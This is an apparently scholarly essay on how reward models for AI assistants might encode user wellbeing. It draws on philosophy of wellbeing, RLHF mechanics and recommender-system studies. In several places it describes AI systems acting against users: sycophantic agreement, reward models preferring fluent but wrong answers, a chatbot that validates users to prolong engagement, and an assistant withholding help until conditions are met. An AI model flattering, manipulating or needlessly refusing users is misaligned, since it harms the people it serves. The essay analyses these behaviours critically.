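# Which account of user wellbeing reward models for assistants should encode

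## What a reward model learns and what could count as good for a user

A reward model scores an AI assistant's answers. Developers train it on judgements about which answers are better, then train the assistant to give answers that earn high scores. The assistant starts out as a large language model, which has learned to continue text from a very large collection of writing. The reward model guides much of the later training that turns it into something people can ask for help. Because this training makes high-scoring answers more common, the reward model determines what the assistant treats as good for the user, whether or not anybody intended it to.

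Many requests, such as one for a spreadsheet formula, don't require a theory of the good, because the answer either works or doesn't. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training on people's preferences does well in cases like that, where a user can judge success at once, and does worse when people bring an assistant their relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. For these harder requests, a developer has to decide whether to reward the answer users say they prefer, the answer they would prefer if they knew more, or the answer that serves goods such as health and friendship whether or not they prefer it. Developers who don't decide usually end up rewarding what people say they prefer, because those ratings are the cheapest data to collect.

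### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early method, developed at OpenAI. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, each with one answer ranked above the other, and ranking nine yields 36. To make the reward model, the researchers removed the last layer of a language model, which produces words, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

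That number gets its meaning from comparisons. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the model assumes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model so that winners score above losers by about the right margin. Solving the formula for the margin gives the logarithm of the odds. If 70% of raters choose A, the gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% majority gives a gap of about 2.2 and an even split gives zero. Economists will recognise the logit model of consumer choice, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out.

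A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding five to both scores changes none of the predictions, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point themselves, and they set it at the average score of the contractors' example answers. A high score therefore cannot show that an answer helped anyone. If both answers to a question are harmful, the model still learns to score the preferred one higher.

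The gap also reflects how many raters chose A but not how strongly raters felt. It is the same 0.85 whether seven raters barely favour A and three think it is dangerous, or seven love A and three only slightly prefer the other answer. Some developers have collected strength of preference but used little of it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer, then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

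Next the developer trains the assistant to raise the score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the assistant tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates. Rawat gives the solution, in which the trained assistant produces each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the assistant began by giving A and B equally often. With λ = 1, a score gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A by 7/3, and the assistant gives A 70% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With λ = 0.1, the odds become roughly 4,800 to 1, so the assistant almost never gives B, even though three raters in ten preferred it.

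So it matters who the raters are. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors were not the people who wrote the prompts, and that the method aligned the assistant to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and at one stage about 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. On a sample of the same pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

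A reward model can still be a good predictor. When Bai and colleagues trained one only on helpfulness data, its score gaps matched the raters' actual choices very closely. But such a model predicts choices, and raters can choose badly. The same crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, even though they had been told that lying isn't helpful. In one test item, the better answer to a question about how US presidential elections work admitted ignorance, and the worse one was a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models strongly favoured the fluent one. The researchers had written that item by hand, and it probably looked unlike anything in the training data, so it shows how a reward model can fail but not how often.

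Human raters are no longer the only source of judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as a mixture in which human feedback remains central but developers add data that models generate from written specifications of how the assistant should behave. An AI judge can also compare answers in place of a person, or score each answer against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the rubric reward as a weighted sum of the judge's scores on each criterion. For example, if a rubric gives weight 0.6 to doing what the user asked and 0.4 to getting the facts right, an answer that scores 1 on the request and 0.5 on the facts earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

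Whoever writes a rubric has to state what counts and how much, which a set of comparisons leaves implicit. The judgement then comes from whoever wrote the criteria and whatever shaped the AI judge, rather than from a sample of people. Other developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Rawat shows that this method relies on the same formula, with the score implicit in the assistant's own probabilities. Developers using either technique still have to decide what the judgements should track.

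### Three accounts of what is good for a person

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what makes a life go well for the person living it. They mean what is good in itself rather than what only leads to other good things. *Welfare* (Heathwood 2010) gives the example of advice to marry, exercise and keep up with friends. The advice may be excellent, but it doesn't explain what exercise and friends are good for.

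Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does. Reward designers do better to split desire theories in two, because what users want now and what they would want after reflection call for different data. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a book-length study mostly by Google researchers, makes this distinction in its chapter on wellbeing.

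**Preferences as they are.** On the simplest account, a person's life goes better to the extent that she gets what she actually wants. Heathwood imagines a woman who cares little for pleasure and wants above all to climb the world's tallest peaks. How well her life goes seems to depend on whether she climbs them, and it would be strange to tell her that her life went badly because she spent most of it cold and tired. The account appeals mainly because it lets each person decide what counts as success in her own life.

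Satisfying a desire can fail to benefit a person when the desire rests on a mistake. In Heathwood's example, a person wants to drink what is in the glass in front of him because he thinks it is water, but it is sulphuric acid. Satisfying that desire does him no good. A defender can answer, surely rightly, that he really wants water. But that answer already relies on what he would have asked for had he known, rather than on what he asked for.

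**Informed preferences.** The natural fix is to count only what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. This handles the acid case and a less dramatic one from the Stanford Encyclopedia. An orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood may now stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what either of those lives is like, so he stays. He might have been better off outside, but we can't tell from his present preference.

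The standard objection is that a person's better-informed self may be so different from them that its preferences are a poor guide to what is good for them. Heathwood supposes that his ideal self, with vastly greater powers of appreciation, would like caviar and experimental music. His actual self hates both, so serving him caviar tonight would not benefit him. Theorists have several ways of keeping the idealized self closer to the actual person, but they disagree about which works.

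**Objective goods.** On this account, some things benefit a person whether or not she wants them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, health and achievement. People are led to this account by the case of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If wellbeing is only getting what one wants with full information, her life is going very well. Many people conclude instead that it lacks something. The encyclopedia also gives the opposing view that, if she is informed and not neurotic, counting grass is the best life for her.

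Heathwood objects to the list with the example of a carpenter who finds the highest forms of intellectual activity completely hollow and is happy with his work and his softball. If knowledge is good for people whether or not they care about it, he would gain something by trudging through organic chemistry for its own sake, but nobody who loved him would suggest it. Gabriel and colleagues also ask who gets to decide what goes on the list, a question that is more pressing when the list belongs to a company with millions of users.

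Objective lists do not by themselves justify paternalism, that is, overriding or steering people's choices for their own good, though people often reject the lists because they expect them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that someone can hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and also a strict rule against paternalism. The list may even include running one's own life.

Hedonists reject all three accounts and hold that only felt experience counts, as the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank believing them real. Many people would refuse to plug in. Hedonism changes little about most of the work of building a reward model, because no instrument measures pleasure directly. A hedonist has to ask people how they feel, and so ends up with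 much the same data as everyone else. When testing whether the assistant helped, however, a hedonist would track users' moods over time and give no separate credit for goals reached or truths learned. If hardship or the assistant itself has changed what people want, a hedonist would not object as long as they feel better now and will go on feeling better.

### What wellbeing is and what counts as evidence of it

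An account of wellbeing is a theory of what makes a life go well. A feedback signal is the data a reward model learns from, such as ratings, clicks, or a judge's scores. People often treat the two as the same thing, which causes most of the confusion in this area.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses R* for how well the person really fares over the interaction, which nobody can observe, and R̂* for the system's estimate of it from behaviour, feedback and language. Philosophers who debate desire theories and objective lists disagree about what R* is, while the choice between thumbs-up ratings and a follow-up survey is about how to estimate it well. Better surveys cannot settle the philosophical dispute, and even if it were settled, developers would still have to work out which survey to run.

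Gabriel and colleagues make the point in the vocabulary of psychology. Since wellbeing is not directly observable, researchers use proxies, and a good proxy has high construct validity, meaning that it relates closely to the hidden thing it stands for. Easy proxies are often poor ones. Income is easy to measure and frequently fails to translate into satisfaction with life. Illness looks like a strong proxy for how people fare near the end of life, yet they cite a study in which it accounted for only 20% of the variation in the wellbeing people reported. (Even that comparison sets one proxy against another.)

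Someone who believes in objective goods can still learn from ratings. Suppose a developer thinks knowledge benefits people whether or not they want it. She can show readers two explanations of how vaccines work and ask which taught them more. Their ratings are evidence about what they learned, and she can use them without assuming that an explanation is good for readers because they like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a closely related position, an objective list theory "with a desire-based epistemology", in which the goods are objective and we identify them by what people would want if informed. Conversely, a developer who thinks wellbeing is getting what one wants has good reason to distrust the ratings of hired strangers, because they are evidence of what the strangers want, not of what the user wants.

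Two developers with opposed accounts could therefore collect the same ratings and train the same reward model. They would disagree about what to do when raters reliably pick an answer that seems to leave users worse off. The developer who equates wellbeing with actual preferences has no reason to change the ratings if they report what users want. The other has grounds to correct or reweight the data, or to find another signal. Rawat makes the economist's version of this point, writing that preference optimization "is not welfare analysis" unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation. This requires a further assumption that ties choices to benefit, which the comparisons cannot provide.

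Developers do not always say which assumption they are making. Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's longer-run functioning and life outcomes, and they decline to commit to any one philosophical doctrine. Their examples of good outcomes include less regret, progress toward goals and more accurate beliefs. Regret seems to concern informed preferences, goals reflect the preferences people already have, and accurate beliefs seem to be an objective good. This mixture works as long as the measures rise together, but when a user makes progress toward her goal because she holds a flattering false belief about it, someone has to choose between progress and accuracy. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that developers be open about the conception of wellbeing behind their designs. They leave open the separate and consequential question of whether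 an assistant should actively improve its users' wellbeing or only avoid harming it.

A stated preference is what a person says she wants or likes in a rating, a comparison or a survey. A revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from what she does, such as copying the answer into an email, asking a follow-up question or coming back the next day. Economists turned to choices because pleasure is private and hard to compare between people, whereas anyone can watch what a shopper buys. Stated and revealed preferences can conflict, as when a man tells his assistant that he wants to be asleep by eleven but is still chatting to it at two. Gabriel and colleagues warn that an assistant with access only to revealed preferences may serve a user's immediate goals at the expense of her long-term wellbeing. Sharma and colleagues have a similar worry about ratings, since most preference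 datasets record what people like in the short term.

A person's own statements do not always agree with each other either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the qualities people said they prioritized in an assistant's answers with the answers they then rated highly. Participants who prioritized a quality favoured answers from models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measurable text features meant to represent it. A developer who asks users what they value and turns the replies into a checklist of such features may be rewarding something the users never had in mind.

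### The café case

A single request can raise most of these difficulties. A user with modest savings tells her assistant that she will resign tomorrow to open a café. She asks it to write her resignation letter and to agree that the plan is a good idea. Three possible answers follow.

- **Answer A** praises the plan and writes the letter.
- **Answer B** writes the letter, names two risks and asks one question.
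- **Answer C** withholds the letter until she has a budget.

The message contains two requests, which fall on either side of the distinction Anderson and colleagues draw between tasks with instant feedback and decisions about a life. She can see within a minute that the letter is polite, has the right date, and says what she meant. It may take a year or more to show whether resigning was a good idea, and the assistant will probably never find out.

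She also has a preference about her life, which is to run a café, and a preference about the answer, which is to hear that running a café is a good idea. Reward models learn from preferences about answers, while the philosophers' theories are mostly about people's preferences for their lives. Gabriel and colleagues mention desire theorists who count only what people want their lives to be like overall and set aside immediate wishes. On that version, her wish for agreement would have no weight of its own.

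The message omits how long she has been planning this and whether she has run someone else's café, has a partner with a salary, or has already signed a lease. Such facts partly determine whether Answer A is sycophantic, meaning that it offers agreement or praise the evidence doesn't justify, and how much she would learn from a budget. Answers A and B both leave the decision to resign to her, but differ in what she reads before she acts. Answer C makes the assistant's help conditional, though she could write the letter herself in ten minutes or ask another assistant for it. A reward model has to score all three answers on one scale.

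## What recommender systems show about learning wants from behaviour

Whichever answer the café user gets, the developer can log what she does next without asking her anything. The developer first has to decide whether that behaviour can be used as a measure of what she wants. Social media companies faced the same decision years ago, and most of the evidence comes from their products. Their recommender systems, the programs that choose and order what each user sees, rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, replies and time spent. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Such a ranking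 treats engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

### Why longer sessions can be worth less

Kleinberg et al. (2023) imagine a smart pantry that orders its owner's food, made by a company that wants her to enjoy it in the long run. The pantry reliably orders milk and sends samples of foods she hadn't heard of and turns out to like. But it serves her badly with Doritos, which she can't resist when they are in front of her. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) had already modelled such failures mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy rather than to earn advertising money, but it can observe only how long they stay, not how much they benefit.

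A user looks through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. Her reflective self weighs up whether to stay, and her impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item hooks the impulsive self, she moves on to the next one before the reflective self gets a say. Four quantities describe the visit:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as she still wants to be there.
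- **W** is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

At the start of the visit she gains v − W from each item, and on average the reflective self has had enough after 1/(1 − q) items. But she can leave only when an item fails to hook her, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives

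expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected value of a session is negative, she stays away and its length is zero.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the reflective self wants five items on average and gains one unit from each. When p = 0.5, the user views one extra item, so the visit lasts six items and is worth 5 − 1 = 4. When p = 0.8, she views four extra items, so the visit lasts nine items and is worth 5 − 4 = 1. A platform that raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore makes her visit 50% longer but reduces its value by 75%.

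The platform could have reached nine items in a better way, by leaving p at 0.5 and raising q to 0.875 with content that holds her considered interest for longer. That visit would be worth 7.

| What the platform serves | p | q | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Content of more lasting interest | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |
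| Extremely moreish content | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The company can't tell from session length alone whether its change left users with a benefit of 1 or 7. Good intentions don't help, because the company lacks information about its users. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6, where they average ten items and give the user no benefit. Beyond that point the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the level of moreishness that maximizes session length leaves the user with no benefit.

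Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose that in the same example an item's average value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. The value of the visit then rises until p reaches about 0.55 and falls after that, reaching zero at about 0.90. Sessions get longer throughout, so engagement is a good guide to value only up to the peak, and session lengths alone don't show where the peak is.

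Kleinberg and colleagues make two assumptions that a critic could reject. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, and they give no value to anything she views after the reflective self has had enough. Someone who enjoys the extra half-hour of videos, and would still say so the next day, loses less than the formula implies. Even so, long sessions can have opposite causes, and the argument depends only on that. How often each cause operates has to be measured by experiment.

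The experiments suggest that overuse is common. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their future screen time, and their use fell substantially. Using a model, the economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a different reason to distrust use as a measure of benefit. Many of the college students they studied used TikTok or Instagram but would have preferred a world without them. A student who quits on her own misses what her friends are doing, so she may decide, after careful thought and not on impulse, to stay on a platform she wishes did not exist.

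### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online work platform. For each person, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

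Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely the ratings vary), but they liked the political ones less, by 0.18 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.06 SD would move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and a loss of 0.18 SD would drop it to about the 43rd.

The effect on anger was much larger. Readers judged that the engagement-ranked tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger, and 0.75 SD more among political tweets. The tweets left readers angrier (0.27 SD) and feeling worse about the other political side (0.17 SD), though also a little happier (0.12 SD). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with the chronological one. Time spent and stated preference agreed weakly about tweets in general but disagreed about politics, so a company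 that checked only the overall average would have concluded that its ranking was working.

The researchers next built a feed based on what users said they wanted. They took the twenty or so tweets that each user had rated, scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the user wanted more like it, and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger and more happiness than Twitter's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

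The pool held only twenty tweets, half of them already picked for engagement, so it may have included few civil tweets from political opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Even within this small pool, though, many tweets tied on the three-point rating scale, and when the researchers broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without narrowing to one side. They could pursue a goal that users had not asked for without lowering the feed's ratings, because they applied it only to tweets that users had rated equally.

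Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) found the opposite pattern for race and religion in *Automating Automaticity*, which compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from fairly automatic reactions, while People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from more deliberate choices. News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in People You May Know. In their laboratory experiments with movie reviews, as summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, people favoured their own group more when rushed. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on unrushed choices, and showed more detectable bias than the people it had learned from.

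The two results are compatible if people disown some of their biases and endorse others. A white user who skips a Black friend's post in a hurry may be dismayed to learn of the pattern. A Democrat who doesn't want to see Republican tweets will often say so even when given time to think. Milli and colleagues offer roughly this explanation, suggesting that political loyalties involve deliberate preferences as well as reflexes. This is a conjecture, since the studies differ in platform and method. If it is right, more considered feedback will remove the biases that people reject on reflection and leave the rest.

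### Trials that changed the feed

The Twitter audit recorded reactions to individual tweets at one point in time. To learn whether a ranking changes people's lives, or even their opinions, researchers have to change the feed and track the effects over time.

The largest early trials took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, with results published in 2023. Academics working with the platforms' owner, Meta, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. This changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. In related trials, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on attitudes either.

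*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) gives a reason for caution about these null results. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Switching the other way had no comparable effect on opinions. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the ranking was gone. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account by the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed.

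So turning an algorithm off does not undo its effects. That weakens the Meta trials as evidence that ranking is harmless. It also complicates the Twitter audit, which treated the accounts people follow as a record of their deliberate choices, because those accounts partly reflect earlier recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues found that people used X more under the ranked feed, but found no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction. They also found no significant effect on affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party relative to one's own.

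In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested feeds that researchers had designed to do some good. Participants used Facebook, Reddit or X on desktop computers, with a browser extension that could reorder, add or remove posts. For six months around the 2024 US election, the 9,386 participants saw either the platforms' normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

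Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point warmth scale. Use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2, while use of X rose by 0.32. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Their scores did not change significantly on a standard five-question measure of wellbeing, which asks, for instance, how often people have felt cheerful or woken up rested.

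The results by feed are more useful to someone designing a reward. Adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 SD but worsened people's experience by 0.068 SD. Promoting constructive posts and demoting hostile ones reduced polarization by almost as much, 0.042 SD, with no significant worsening of experience. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's plain-language account of the trial, suggests that news about the other side may be a bit disheartening. It also acknowledges that the organizers had not really tested the feeds on users beforehand. When a benefit comes with a drop in satisfaction, a developer should therefore ask whether the benefit itself is unpleasant or the product is poorly designed.

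The news feed also failed at what it was built to do. Stray and colleagues measured what participants knew about the news and found that those who saw more of it from credible outlets knew no more than anyone else. Showing people good material therefore doesn't guarantee that they learn from it. But the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment which found that alternatives to engagement ranking can help people form more accurate and less polarized beliefs.

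These trials don't rule out an effect of feeds on wellbeing. Stray and colleagues could change only desktop feeds, while most people use social media on their phones, and only 3,739 participants answered the final survey. The trials do suggest that answers to general questions about a person's mood or life change too little to guide a choice between two rankings. The differences appeared in answers to questions about the feed itself.

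### Asking users to design the feed

If behaviour is a poor guide to what people want and ratings of single posts are a limited one, a platform can ask people to describe the feed they would like. Three studies published in 2026 tried versions of this.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had not engaged with them more. The researchers had screened out people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, so the results don't show how common the gap is.

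In the second part, participants built a feed for one of three fictional users, a liberal, a conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. They chose trustworthy sources, and their feeds leaned left, while a feed ranked by engagement leaned right. Yet both mixed posts from the two sides to a similar degree, which seems to contradict the Twitter audit. But Kim and colleagues had included posts from both sides in the pool, and their participants were choosing for somebody else. People may well want more balance in a stranger's feed than in their own.

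In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people designed feeds for themselves. Everyone began by describing a feed they wanted. Half then wrote a second description, following fuller instructions to consider their purpose, the mood they wanted and anything they wanted to avoid. The other half answered questions from a language model. For example, one participant who had requested news about "my community" was asked which region that was, and answered northeast Ohio. The researchers then built both feeds from real posts on the social network Bluesky and showed them side by side.

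Of those who were interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the one based on their own first description and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% in the other. Fuller instructions on what to think about, without the interview's specific questions, produced no significant improvement. The interview also seems to have raised people's standards, since those who had it rated even the feed from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. Some participants complained that the interview feed was repetitive, because they had described their wishes so narrowly that it showed little else.

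The third approach is to ask users about their values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let Twitter users raise or lower the weight of values such as caring, achievement and novelty, and reordered their feeds using a language model's scores for the values each post expressed. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the new order and the engagement order (Kendall's τ) was 0.06, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so the two orders placed the same post higher in only about 53% of pairs. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could tell the feed built on their values from the original, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once.

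That last difficulty is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that, for assistants, the qualities people said they prioritized did not match the text features meant to represent them. Abstract words such as "caring" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever turns them into scores. The interview avoided some of this by using concrete examples. None of the three studies followed people for months to see whether they stayed satisfied with what they had asked for, or whether they were better off.

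### What the evidence does to each account

Somebody who believes that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants can accept all of these findings, because they count against only one way of measuring wants. Revealed preference, inferred from engagement, fails as a sole measure because in theory it can't distinguish a good visit from a compulsive one, and on Twitter it favoured political tweets that users said they did not want. Engagement still carries some information, as the small overall gain in the audit shows, and some behaviour is more informative than the rest. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. But a return visit shows only that the visit seemed better than the alternative, and the students who wished TikTok didn't exist were returning too.

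This evidence favours stated preference, provided that developers ask well. A few sentences that a user types without help describe her wants poorly. Ratings of individual items are a more reliable way to reduce anger in a feed than to make it politically balanced, if balance is a goal. Accounts of wellbeing disagree about whether a one-sided feed is bad for the user. If her life goes well when she gets what she wants, then a feed that hides the other party's tweets at her request has served her and needs no correction. Anyone who objects on grounds of her wellbeing has to argue that she would want those tweets if she understood more, or that understanding one's opponents is good for a person whether or not she wants it. The objection that one-sided feeds harm the country may be correct, but it isn't about her wellbeing.

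These studies support informed preference less than they seem to, because they compare hasty choices with considered ones, and a considered choice can still rest on false beliefs. The reflective self in the model knows how its own impulses work but may be wrong about the world. No study here gave users the relevant facts, or showed them the consequences of a feed, and then asked again what they wanted. The interviews come closest, since they presented people with cases they had overlooked. They make it plausible that better questions bring out preferences people would stand by, and Agan and colleagues' results suggest that more deliberate choices can be fairer. It is still unknown whether information would change those preferences further.

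The Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows that designers can promote an objective good without requiring users to want it, and with little effect on use. The gains were small, and it is debatable whether they benefit the individual. Warmer feelings towards political opponents may be good for a person in the way that friendship is, or may mainly be good for everyone else. The case that knowledge benefits the individual is much stronger, but the trial found no gain in knowledge. A developer who takes this approach has to measure whether users actually end up with the good, and should expect some of them to enjoy the product less.

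### Where assistants differ from feeds

An assistant's developer can easily collect the same kinds of data as a social network, namely the length of conversations, return visits and, in place of likes, thumbs-up ratings. This data is ambiguous for assistants too, because a long conversation may mean that the user is learning a great deal or that she can't stop.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the two-selves model to systems that include chatbots and asks whether users can correct the problem themselves. One of his examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even when this delays their progress. Suppose validation keeps a user talking for ten minutes on average and a more challenging style for four. A system that maximizes time will switch to the challenging style only if she refuses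 the validating one more than 60% of the time, since 40% of ten minutes is four. Each time she refuses, she also loses the comfort the conversation would have given her. Shirali shows that refusing is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead, and that the system otherwise steers them. A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to mark a reply as unwanted, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to plan.

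An assistant is riskier than a recommender in one respect, because it composes each answer for the person reading it, while a recommender has to choose among posts that people have already written. Kleinberg and colleagues compare engagement optimization to a party host who can bioengineer the chips, and the comparison fits an assistant better than a feed. If training rewards moreishness, the assistant can create moreish content that didn't exist before.

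Other differences favour assistants. A feed's recommender has to infer why someone opened the app, whereas an assistant receives a request, which is a fairly deliberate statement of what the person wants. Users get the next item in a feed by scrolling, but they have to write something to continue a conversation. An assistant can also ask users what they want, and could put a single question to them when the answer matters. Popowski and colleagues used a language model to conduct their interviews, and participants found these no more mentally demanding than writing instructions unaided. The size of the effects is weak evidence about assistants in either direction, because reordering some of the posts on a desktop screen is a mild intervention compared with advising someone to keep or leave her job.

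Behaviour is most reliable as feedback when it has only one likely explanation. If a user pastes a spreadsheet formula and moves on to the next column, the formula probably worked, and the short exchange is a good sign. The user's behaviour in the café conversation has no single likely explanation. A reward for longer conversations would probably favour Answer B over Answer A, since B ends with a question and questions draw replies. The same reward would favour an answer that asked her five pointless questions even more strongly.

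## Whether to reward what users say they prefer

The café user's behaviour is hard to interpret, but the developer could show her the three answers, ask which she prefers and reward that one. There are serious arguments for taking users at their word.

### The argument from personal authority

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for deferring to people's judgment about their own lives in *On Liberty* (1859). A person cares more about her own life than almost anyone else does, and she knows her own feelings and circumstances far better. Outsiders who overrule her have to rely on generalizations, which may be false or may not apply to her. An assistant's developer is such an outsider. Nobody at the company has met the café user, and the conversation contains only a few sentences about her.

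The economist John Harsanyi made a stronger claim, which he called the principle of preference autonomy. He held that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences" (quoted in Heathwood, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). Mill's argument makes the user the best judge of her own good but leaves open what that good is, and Mill himself thought it was pleasure. If Harsanyi is right, her wants determine what is good for her. When a user rates an answer highly and it then turns out badly, a follower of Mill can say that she misjudged her own good, but a follower of Harsanyi has to find some other preference of hers that the answer frustrated to explain why it was bad for her.

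The way people reward one another supports Harsanyi's preference-based view. As Heathwood points out, we reward a friend by giving her something she would love, and an "objectively good" present she doesn't care about would be a worse reward. Defenders of this view can also say that knowledge and friendship look like goods for everyone because almost everyone wants them.

Respect is a separate reason to follow stated preferences. The café user is an adult making a lawful decision about her own money and work, and an assistant that withholds her letter treats her as if she needed permission. Even someone who thinks the café is bad for her can agree that the decision is hers.

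Ratings also give users some protection against the developer's values. A company that replaced its users' preferences with its own idea of a good life would impose that idea on millions of people. If it trains on their ratings, it has to accept some answers that its staff dislike. The protection is only partial, because the company still chooses the raters and writes the question. Even Sharma and colleagues, whose evidence against ratings is the strongest, share the worry about imposing values on users. They hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering its users, even with good intentions.

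Ratings are also easy to collect. A user can rate an answer with one tap while she is still in the situation that led her to ask, and the developer doesn't need a follow-up survey or a theory of the subject she asked about.

### How economists came to count preferences

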